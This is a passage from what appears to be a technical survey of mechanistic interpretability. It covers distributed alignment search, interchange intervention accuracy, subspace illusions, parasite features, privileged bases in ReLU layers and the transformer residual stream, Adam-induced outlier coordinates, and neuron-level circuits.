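The lookup table works because an unrestricted translation can send each hidden state wherever the proof requires. A linear translation has much less freedom, because once we know where it sends as many linearly independent states as the layer has coordinates, we know where it sends all of them. Most work on neural networks permits only linear translations, usually rotations. Under this restriction, requiring disjoint clusters rules out some abstractions that it would allow if every bijection were available.

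After an invertible linear translation, an interchange intervention on one new coordinate changes the base run's hidden state from h_b to

h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w,

where h_s is the source run's hidden state and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The vector r holds the weights that compute the new coordinate from the old ones, and w is the direction in which the hidden state moves when the new coordinate grows by 1. The intervention reads along r and writes along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same vector.

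This is enough to exclude the contrived algorithms for the staircase lamp. In that network h₁ and h₂ copy the two switches, and the lamp is on if they differ by more than ½. Take the algorithm whose variable Z records whether both switches are up. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), Z stays at 0 and the lamp should stay on. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), Z becomes 1 and the lamp should go off. With k = r₁(w₁ − w₂), the formula gives h₁ − h₂ = 1 − k in the first case and k − 1 in the second. These have the same absolute value, so the lamp is in the same state in both cases. No invertible linear translation can therefore give Z a coordinate of its own, and we already know that a cluster of both coordinates fails. The algorithm in which Z records whether at least one switch is up fails too, because it requires the lamp to be off in the first case and on in the second.

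### Distributed alignment search

The lamp network has two coordinates, so we can check every linear translation by hand. For larger networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to search for a suitable rotation.

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates in each high-level variable's cluster.
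2. Start with a random rotation of the layer.
3. Draw a base input and a source input for each variable under intervention. Run the high-level model with that intervention and record its output as the right answer.
4. Run the network on the same inputs up to the chosen layer. Rotate the hidden states, copy the clusters from the source states into the base state, rotate back, and finish the run.
5. Adjust the rotation so that the right answer becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
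6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, then score the rotation on interventions that played no part in fitting it.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) contrasts this with interventions on the standard coordinates, which assume that each high-level variable sits in particular neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* points out that swapping individual neurons is the special case in which the translation is the identity. It also allows any invertible linear map in place of a rotation.

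A layer of 16 neurons has only 16 single neurons to search, but specifying a direction in it takes 15 continuous numbers. Gradient descent makes searching over directions practical.

The method's clusters are different coordinates of the rotated layer, so they can't overlap. The search tests whether some rotation makes such clusters behave correctly, not whether they are disjoint. The method also doesn't construct the maps from clusters to high-level values. Sutter and colleagues note that it relies almost entirely on the output and takes a good match there as evidence that suitable maps exist.

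### What the accuracy score measures

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's most probable output matches the high-level model's output. A score of 100% over all possible interchange interventions would mean that the two models agree on all of them. Experimenters test only a sample of these interventions, and the score is usually below 100%.

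An imperfect score is best compared with a simple baseline. In the tilted conjunction, y₁ and y₂ are the two input bits on axes turned by 20 degrees. Suppose we use y₁ as the cluster for the first bit. Of the 16 pairs of base and source, the high-level model outputs 1 for the four in which the source's first bit and the base's second bit are both 1. The network outputs 1 for only one of these, in which both inputs are (1, 1), and correctly outputs 0 for the other twelve pairs. Its accuracy is therefore 13 out of 16, or 81%, compared with 75% for a network that always outputs 0. After the right rotation, the score is 100%.

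The score therefore depends heavily on which interventions the experimenter samples. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues chose interventions in which each pair of items matches half the time, in both the base and source inputs. If the base and source are chosen independently, an intervention that did nothing would score 50%.

### Neurons, rotations and reversible networks

In that task, each of the four items is a list of four numbers, and the network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Sutter and colleagues compared three classes of maps on the task, fitting them to 1,280,000 interventions and testing them on 10,000 others.

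The first class of maps leaves the neurons unchanged. For this class, the experimenters built the clusters greedily, adding to each one the neuron that most reduced the error. The second class contains orthogonal matrices. These can include reflections, but that makes no difference because flipping the sign of a coordinate doesn't change the effect of swapping it. The third class contains reversible networks, which can transform the space nonlinearly without losing information. Each layer splits the coordinates into halves p and q, adds a function of q to p, then adds a function of the new p to q. Subtracting the same amounts in the opposite order undoes both steps. The main experiments stacked ten of these layers.

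The trained network solved the task almost perfectly. Using the neurons unchanged generally gave the lowest scores. Orthogonal maps scored well in the early layers but much worse in the third, both for the algorithm that computes both equalities and for one that computes only the first. A researcher limited to rotations would conclude that the network computes the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by the third layer. With reversible networks as the maps, scores were close to perfect in all three layers, so they no longer gave evidence about where the equalities are computed.

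The same happened to the difference between a trained and an untrained network. In a network with random weights, the most flexible maps still scored over 80% in the first layer for the algorithm with both equalities. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually during training.

A more direct check is to build a network whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues did this with a task on three pairs of items, where the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm computes "first and middle match" and "middle and last match", and returns yes if either holds. The other computes "first or last matches" and "middle matches", and returns yes if both hold. The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in separate neurons of its second layer, and another network to do the same with the second algorithm's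 variables. They then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives approximate accuracies for the second layer.

| Algorithm in the network | Algorithm tested | Neurons or orthogonal map | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conjunctions | Two conjunctions | 100% | 100% |
| Two conjunctions | One conjunction | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| One conjunction | One conjunction | 100% | 100% |
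| One conjunction | Two conjunctions | 65% | 100% |

The interventions changed the correct output half the time, so doing nothing would score 50%. Unlike the flexible maps, the restricted maps identify the right algorithm in both networks. This is the best evidence in these experiments that restricting the maps makes causal abstraction informative again. However, the training had placed the variables in neurons, which is the easiest case for a restricted map.

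Linear comparisons can also distinguish algorithms without a search for high-level variables. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and generated 100 transformers for each, all at least 96% accurate. Their measure is near 1 when linear similarity does not distinguish two algorithms' networks and near 0 when it does. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but 0.01 between these and the two that count duplicates. Sun and Toneva still regard alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for saying that a network implements it.

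### Finding the indirect object

Sutter and colleagues repeated the comparison on language models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the model then outputs the other name. They intervened on a cluster of half the coordinates in the middle layer.

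Only the two larger models learned the task, but reversible networks could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size, and somewhat worse for the two smaller models after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the hidden states of small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder to extract.

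The largest model started to solve the task around training step 3,000. A reversible network of eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, including before the first step. The score of a four-layer network dipped around step 1,000, and shallower networks reached perfect scores only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

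These tests used new sentences but the same names the maps were fitted on. With new names, maps fitted to an untrained model fail. On the trained 410-million-parameter model, reversible networks still scored perfectly with new names, and orthogonal maps scored reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained models therefore seem to depend on the maps having been fitted on the same names.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the fitting can fail. In one run, the error stayed flat for thousands of steps and then suddenly dropped. One of five further versions of the 410-million-parameter model learned the task but did not align even with a flexible map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not trained the map well enough.

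### An illusion in a subspace

A high score can mislead even when the map is a rotation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) describes one way this can happen, and a layer of three neurons is enough to reproduce it. Suppose the input is a number x, the neurons hold h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is 0 in every ordinary run, so x affects the output only through h₃.

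We can also swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. With base x = 3 and source x = 7, the two states differ by 4 in h₁, and the swap adds half of this difference to each of h₁ and h₂. The base state (3, 0, 3) becomes (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for x = 7. The swap gives the right output for every base and source, even though h₃ keeps its base value. It uses the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to change h₂, which is normally 0.

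Makelov and colleagues regard such a result as unfaithful because it uses directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues (2024) reply that a real representation can also lie partly along ignored directions. For example, suppose h₁ and h₂ both hold x and the output is h₂. The layer stores x along the diagonal, and swapping along the diagonal turns (3, 3) into (7, 7). Half of that direction lies along h₁, which the output doesn't depend on, but it would be odd to call the result an illusion.

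I think the reply is right that using an ignored direction is not in itself a fault. But the two networks behave differently if we leave the unread neuron out of the swap. In the second network, swapping h₂ alone still gives 7. In the first, it replaces 0 with 0, so the output stays at 3. The first network does use x, so the illusion is only about where x is stored, but locating variables is much of what disjoint clusters were supposed to do.

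### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, describes a worse case, where the network doesn't use the relation that the search finds. This case requires two directions in a layer. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, such as the gender of a sentence's subject. A steering direction changes some output when we push the state along it, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can read along the first and write along the second, so that gender appears to control the verb. This can happen even if the network uses both directions.

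Suppose the gender coordinate is between 1 and 1.2 for feminine subjects and between −1.2 and −1 for masculine ones. The steering coordinate is between −0.5 and 0.5 for every sentence, and the verb becomes plural above 2 and singular below −2. The map adds twice the difference in the gender coordinate to the steering coordinate. Replacing a masculine subject with a feminine one then adds at least 4, which raises the steering coordinate to at least 3.5 and makes the verb plural. Swapping one feminine subject for another changes the steering coordinate by at most 0.4, which is too little to affect the verb.

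The factor of 2 could be anything from 1.25 to 7.5. It must be large enough to carry every state across the threshold when gender changes, and small enough to leave the state alone when it doesn't. The general condition says that such a factor exists:

gap / spread > (max + threshold) / (2 × margin).

Here, the gap (the smallest distance from any state to a steering threshold) is 1.5, and the maximum (the largest steering coordinate) is 0.5. The spread (the variation in gender coordinate within one gender) is 0.2, and the margin (the distance of each gender from zero) is 1. The condition is therefore 7.5 > 1.25. The two directions must differ but need not be perpendicular.

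The theorem also requires that the network already give the algorithm's answer when nobody intervenes, a premise its statement omits. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so if the network produces a singular verb after a feminine subject and the algorithm produces a plural one, no linear map can make them agree.

Rotations need stricter conditions because they read and write along the same direction. A rotation can pass on at most half the difference in gender, here 1.2, which is too little to reach the threshold. It succeeds if each gender's margin exceeds the maximum plus the threshold, here 2.5, and if states of the same gender are close enough together. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes states the wrong way. Adding the two repairs it.)

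The experiments used a class of maps only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map rotates the layer, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The intervention swaps one of these coordinates. The rule tested in the agreement task gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. Every subject in the data is singular, so no competent model follows this rule. The experimenters fitted maps to 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, the larger class gave strong control of the verb through gender. Rotations gave some control, but less consistently.

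Tests on two further models suggest that rotations can also give misleading results. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which an intervention raises the odds of the intended verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, this factor was typically 8 for the best rotation and 17 for the best map from the larger class. In GPT-2 Medium, the factors were about 13 and 12, and *Parasite Features* leaves open why rotations did as well as the larger class there. A rotation that lets gender control verb number is misleading in either model, because choosing the verb's number does not require gender.

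A researcher might believe the result in the second task, where Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. The model gets 99.1% of these sums right, and it could use a variable that records whether to carry a one. A search over rotations could not locate this variable, but a search over the larger class of maps found a direction that, when swapped, raised or lowered the answer by 10, as the algorithm requires.

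This direction seems to be a parasite. Deleting the direction's two-dimensional subspace left the model 98.8% accurate, compared with 99.1% after deleting random subspaces, though this is not conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The same information about carrying could also be used to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each amount, even though nobody thinks the model carries numbers as large as 7.

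For the third check, the experimenters moved hidden states to every part of the two-dimensional space and recorded the output. Ordinary sums with and without a carry fell into separate groups, but both groups lay in a neutral region where the intervention changed nothing. The regions that raised or lowered the answer lay along a perpendicular direction. In ordinary subject–verb agreement, by contrast, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

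A weakness of the argument is that its definition requires the two directions to be causally independent. *Parasite Features* gives conditions that should usually guarantee this, such as unrelated properties in the training data, but no general test. The gender example is clear because we know English grammar. The conclusion in the addition example depends on the three checks, and the model might still represent the carry in a non-linear way that the checks did not cover.

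### Where restricted maps are too narrow

Narrowing the class further would remove more parasites, but it would also exclude real variables. Suppose a layer stores two numbers along directions 60 degrees apart. The axes of a rotation are perpendicular, so no rotation gives each number its own axis. A general linear map can give each number its own coordinate because it can read a number along one direction and write it along another, but parasites also depend on this freedom.

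Linear maps are not enough for some networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they call onion representations. The direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude stores the position. For example, suppose the symbols a and b have perpendicular directions, and the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a is stored as (1.01, 0.1). To read it, one finds the largest component, which is a at size 1, subtracts it to get (0.01, 0.1), and does the same for b and then a.

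No linear subspace holds the first symbol by itself. The first coordinate adds up every occurrence of a, so swapping it would also change the information stored about later positions. A non-linear map can separate the layers and give each position its own coordinate. If we allowed only linear maps, we would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable for each position.

It is less clear how common this is in large models. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables needed several linear dimensions. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that models use representations too complicated for rotations to capture.

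A representation can also appear non-linear because of the choice of high-level variable. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on moves in the board game Othello and found a non-linear representation of which squares were black or white. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a linear representation of whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. Colour is the XOR of that property with whose turn it is, so a model that represents the property linearly can appear to represent colour non-linearly.

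Another way to choose directions is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions in a large dictionary. It often has more directions than the layer has coordinates, so it is not strictly a translation. Its features are still linear, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) groups sparse autoencoders with learned rotations because both compute a feature's value by projecting the hidden state onto a line.

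The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares such methods on common tasks. Distributed alignment search did best at locating causal variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than untransformed neurons. This favours learned rotations as a tool, but the comparison is slightly uneven because the search trains on the high-level model's answers, which are also used for scoring, while a sparse autoencoder learns only from the activations. The benchmark also includes the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which rotations failed to find.

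### Ways to choose the class

Enlarging the class of maps never lowers the best attainable accuracy, so we can't use accuracy to decide when to stop enlarging it. The same problem came up earlier in the debate about probes, and Sutter and colleagues review several remedies proposed there.

One option is to penalise complex maps. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) proposed plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring the length of the shortest description of the probe together with its errors. Either approach would penalise the lookup table, which needs an entry for every pair of inputs. But the plot doesn't determine how much accuracy to trade for simplicity, and a short description doesn't guarantee that a variable is real, since the map behind a parasite feature is just as short as the map behind a genuine linear one.

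Hewitt and Liang (2019) suggested control tasks, in which a probe must learn arbitrary labels. If the probe does as well on these as on the real property, its success is weak evidence about the network. Arora and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to interventions. The agreement task and the attempts to make a carry add 7 also work as controls. In both, the larger class of linear maps can produce effects chosen in advance, so its success at adding 10 is weak evidence. An untrained network is another control, and the flexible maps failed it on the equality task. But passing one control doesn't rule out every parasite, because each parasite depends on its own pair of directions.

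Tests on new inputs can expose maps that have memorised their examples, as the experiment with new names did, but not maps that have learned a general rule of their own. The equality task draws its items from a continuum, so practically every test input was new, and flexible maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks. Parasites also pass such tests. In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the experimenters fitted a map that made the topic of a review, entertainment or food, control whether the model judged it positive or negative. When they tested the map with nouns and adjectives not used in the fitting, swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended verdict by about 37.

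One could also prefer the class of maps whose score rises as the network learns the task. For the names task, this favours linear maps. Sutter and colleagues lean that way but say they cannot justify the step formally.

All these remedies also start from a particular set of coordinates. If we record the cube of every activation instead of the activation itself, the neurons and their clusters stay the same. But a rotation of the cubed values is generally not a linear map of the original ones, so the two records permit different variables and differ in which maps count as simple. To justify preferring the original record, we have to appeal to how the network uses its activations. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of them, so it can read a linear feature in one step, while reading a weighted sum of cubes would take more computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept ease of reading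 as a decent heuristic for linear maps in both neuroscience and deep learning, though researchers in both fields dispute it.

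## Coordinates singled out by a network's architecture and training

A network applies its non-linear functions to neurons one at a time, which is one reason to treat neurons, rather than an arbitrary translation of them, as the network's real variables. Coordinates singled out like this form a privileged basis. Researchers use the term loosely, sometimes for a feature of the architecture and sometimes for a result of training, but it can be defined exactly in terms of symmetry.

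Suppose a layer's activation vector is h, and the next layer receives Wh, where W is a weight matrix. If we replace h with Ah, for some invertible matrix A, and W with WA⁻¹, the next layer receives WA⁻¹Ah, which is still Wh. If we can also adjust the earlier weights so that the layer's activation is Ah on every input, we have a second network with the same architecture and function but different coordinates. Neither the architecture nor the function then gives a reason to choose h over Ah. The basis is privileged to the extent that no such adjustment exists.

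A network of two linear layers computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ without changing this function, so the network's hidden coordinates are arbitrary.

Every translation is exact, so a causal model in terms of Ah always exists. The symmetry test also requires this model to be another network of the same kind, so it yields a class of translations that doesn't depend on accuracy scores.

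### Neurons after a ReLU

A ReLU, one of the most common non-linear functions in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone. Let z be the vector that enters the ReLU. The earlier weights can turn z into Az for any A, but the later weights can undo the change only if some matrix B satisfies

ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z)

for every z. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which matrices A have such a B, for ReLU and for several other functions. For ReLU, three substitutions are enough. Write eⱼ for the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, and aⱼ for column j of A.

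1. Put z = −eⱼ. The right side is 0, so ReLU(−aⱼ) = 0, which means that aⱼ has no negative entries.
2. Put z = eⱼ. The left side is ReLU(aⱼ), which is just aⱼ, and the right side is column j of B. So B = A.
3. Put z = eⱼ − eₖ. The ReLU turns z into eⱼ, so ReLU(aⱼ − aₖ) = aⱼ. Wherever aⱼ has a positive entry, subtracting the matching entry of aₖ must leave it unchanged, so that entry of aₖ is 0.

Each row of A therefore has at most one positive entry and zeros elsewhere. Since A is invertible, every row and column has exactly one positive entry. Such a matrix reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. Every matrix of this form works, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c.

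A 45-degree rotation applied before a ReLU, for example, cannot in general be undone by a matrix applied after it. Without the rotation, the ReLU maps (0, −1) to (0, 0) and (1, −1) to (1, 0). The rotation turns these two inputs into about (0.71, −0.71) and (1.41, 0), which the ReLU maps to (0.71, 0) and (1.41, 0). No matrix in the later weights can recover the original outputs, because any matrix that sends (0.71, 0) to zero also sends twice that vector to zero, not to (1, 0).

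Other activation functions give similar results. The sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, permits only reordering. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that for ReLU, sigmoid and GELU, every permitted matrix is a reordering combined with a rescaling of individual neurons. Godfrey and colleagues also prove a converse for ReLU. If all the permitted matrices map some finite set of rays to itself, each ray must lie along the positive or negative direction of a neuron's axis, so one could recover the neurons from the symmetries alone.

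According to the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues, the translations that preserve every constructive abstraction work by recoding single variables and then permuting them. Reordering and rescaling neurons is a special case. So if disjoint clusters of ReLU neurons support a high-level model, the matching clusters support it in every reordered or rescaled version of the network.

Godfrey and colleagues checked the theory on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated the layers of a similar network one after another, retraining the rest each time. Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy,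 and the loss was about as large as if the rotated layers had kept random weights.

### The residual stream

A transformer layer reads the residual stream x through one set of weights and adds its result to the stream through another:

new x = x + W_out f(W_in x).

Here f stands for whatever the layer does in between, such as applying its neurons. Now rotate the stream by R from the start. Replace W_in with W_in R⁻¹ and W_out with R W_out. The layer then computes

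Rx + R W_out f(W_in R⁻¹Rx) = R(x + W_out f(W_in x)).

The stream enters and leaves this layer, and every later one, rotated by R. The unembedding, the final matrix that turns the stream into a score for each token, absorbs R⁻¹, so the outputs don't change. Every layer must use the same R because all layers add to the same vector. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore fits a single orthogonal matrix for the whole stream when it aligns two trained transformers, but a separate reordering of neurons for each feed-forward layer.

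The derivation so far works for any invertible R, but normalisation narrows the choice. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotations and reflections preserve length, so applying one before RMSNorm gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Most other matrices do not have this property.

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation therefore commutes with LayerNorm only if it maps the line in this direction to itself, so LayerNorm singles out one direction, not every coordinate. If every layer reads the stream through a LayerNorm, no layer uses the mean, so we can subtract it from everything the layers write. The stream then has mean zero, and LayerNorm does the same as RMSNorm, which doesn't single out this direction.

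Both kinds of normalisation usually then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, treats the symmetry as exact only for rotations that preserve the gains and as approximate for other rotations. This is correct if the reading weights only undo the rotation, but if they can also rescale, they can absorb any rotation as long as no gain is zero.

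For example, suppose the normalised vector is (a, b), the gains are 2 and 1, and a neuron adds the results to get 2a + b. A quarter turn changes the vector to (−b, a), and the gains turn this into (−2b, a). The neuron still computes 2a + b if its reading weights are changed to −½ and 2. Rotating the old weights would instead give −1 and 1, and the neuron would compute 2b + a. It is easier to multiply the gains into the reading weights before rotating anything, as McCann does in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026).

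| Part of the network | Linear changes of coordinates that the weights can absorb |
|---|---|
| Layer with no non-linear function | Any invertible matrix |
| Neurons after a ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Neurons after a sigmoid | Reordering |
| Residual stream without normalisation | Any invertible matrix, the same for all layers |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation or reflection, the same for all layers, and a uniform rescaling |

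Requiring disjoint clusters is therefore much less justified for residual-stream coordinates than for neurons. Suppose a transformer stores the two bits of the tilted conjunction in its residual stream. Its weights can absorb the rotation that gives each bit its own coordinate, which yields a second transformer with the same architecture and outputs. If we count the two as the same network, the clusters only need to be disjoint after some rotation. This justifies fitting a rotation to the residual stream, but not to a layer of neurons, where the weights can't absorb it.

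### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

Some individual coordinates of the stream stand out in trained transformers, although this argument implies that they should not. Tim Dettmers reported that in large models certain coordinates reach values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced outliers, which they defined as values above 6 or below −6.

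To avoid depending on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is large when a few values are extreme. In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction look like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, and sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian. If a model stored every feature along a random direction, the coordinates of its stream at any one token should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian.

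If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the rest are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation would spread the large value over all the coordinates and bring the kurtosis down to about 3. The real activations followed this pattern, with kurtosis far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Kurtosis above 3 is evidence of privileged axes, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule them out, because features could also be Gaussian along such axes.

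Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes, LayerNorm and rounding, and ruled out both.

LayerNorm depends slightly on the coordinates, through its mean and its gains. When it was replaced with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector, the model performed equally well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Rounding was another possible cause, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, and keeping large features in separate coordinates might help. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss. The researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. One used the same rotation whenever a layer read from the stream, and its inverse whenever a layer wrote to it. The other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the original, though they should have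 done worse if training had needed the standard coordinates for precision. The kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3.

In the model with one shared rotation, the outliers were absent from the stream but reappeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers computed. In the model with separate rotations, only slight traces remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers seem to arise when many layers work in the same coordinates and reinforce each other's tendency to favor certain ones.

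The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's update by the square root of the average. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 3). Ordinary gradient descent moves them in proportion to 4 and 3, whatever axes we use. Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it moves both weights equally. If we first rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam changes only the first new coordinate, which moves the original weights in proportion to 4 and 3. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam for this reason but did not claim to have proved that it was the cause.

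Two other researchers later compared the optimizers directly by training a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not depend on the axes. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with gradient descent. The gradient descent run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers, at least in a small model. But Adam alone is not enough, since the outliers almost vanished when every read and write had its own rotation.

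*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) extends the comparison to nine optimisers. It predicts that gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with a single scale do not depend on the axes, while Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor do. The nine split this way in its experiments, even when they all used the same learning-rate schedule. Unusual coordinates may therefore become rarer if developers switch to optimisers in the first group, without any change in what the models compute.

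The choice of axes can also affect how fast a model learns. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) rotate the gradient into new coordinates, compute the update there, and rotate the update back. They report training language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as with AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

### Whether separate training runs agree

If concepts belonged to particular coordinates, networks trained separately on the same task might represent them in the same coordinates, but only up to the order of those coordinates. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that reordering the hidden units before training with gradient descent or Adam has the same effect as reordering them afterwards. So training doesn't favor neuron 17 over neuron 18 for any concept.

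The neurons of two trained networks agree only to a limited extent, even when their order is ignored. Brown and colleagues matched the neurons of two image classifiers one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total covariance. The match hardly improved when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two random ones. Since the rotation experiments had shown that a network depends on its particular neurons, the results together mean that many different sets of neurons work about equally well. The match improved considerably when Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into the other and kept them frozen.

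Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, allowing only a reordering and rescaling of the channels in between. At all but one layer, the combined network lost less than 10% accuracy. When they allowed any linear map instead, it lost almost none. Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much of the difference between the networks, but not all.

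McCann compared the residual streams of nine versions of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version failed on the others, and from the third layer on its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

McCann argues that these rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. The distance between a rotation matrix and the identity matrix was 31.99 on average, and theory predicts 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because merely reordering the coordinates so that every one moves also gives a distance of exactly 32. The distance to the nearest reordering is better evidence. It was 29.6, about what one would expect for a random rotation. Even after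 rotation, the activity of matching features in two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, so the rotation does not fully explain how the models differ.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds shared axes inside the feed-forward and attention branches but not in the residual stream. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) does find similar patterns of activity along individual residual-stream coordinates in independently trained language models, though the agreement is weaker than in convolutional networks. It suggests that a coordinate which gets most of its input from a few neurons may inherit their behaviour.

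These findings may be compatible. McCann's distance adds up differences over all 512 coordinates. If two models shared one coordinate perfectly, the distance to the nearest reordering would fall by only about 0.03, no more than the variation McCann reports. A few shared coordinates could easily go unnoticed if the models' streams otherwise differed by a random rotation.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) shows how much freedom remains in the choice of axes. Two 12-layer models trained from different seeds represented the same concepts along directions about 90 degrees apart, even after Oskin aligned the models' output directions. Oskin then drew a basis at random and added a training penalty that pushed the middle layers to organise their activity along it. The models adopted the basis with no change in quality.

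### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons are the candidate variables that a network's architecture most clearly singles out, but for years most researchers thought them too hard to interpret and used sparse autoencoders instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier work tested the wrong coordinates. A feed-forward block computes its neurons' activations, multiplies them by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the values after this multiplication, where the architecture no longer singles out particular coordinates.

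Arora and colleagues tested both on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice between a singular and a plural verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed all the others at their average values. A set of units is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb as strongly as before. To reach the same faithfulness, they needed about 100 times fewer neurons than output coordinates. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores, which matched sparse autoencoders. (A neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two.)

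The factor of 100 is consistent with the symmetry argument, but it does not isolate the effect of the choice of axes. The two descriptions differ by more than a rotation, because the block has more neurons than outputs.

A second test used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to select 23 of these neurons and sort them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying Austin. They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in the "saying a capital" group was enough to switch most answers from the capital to the state.

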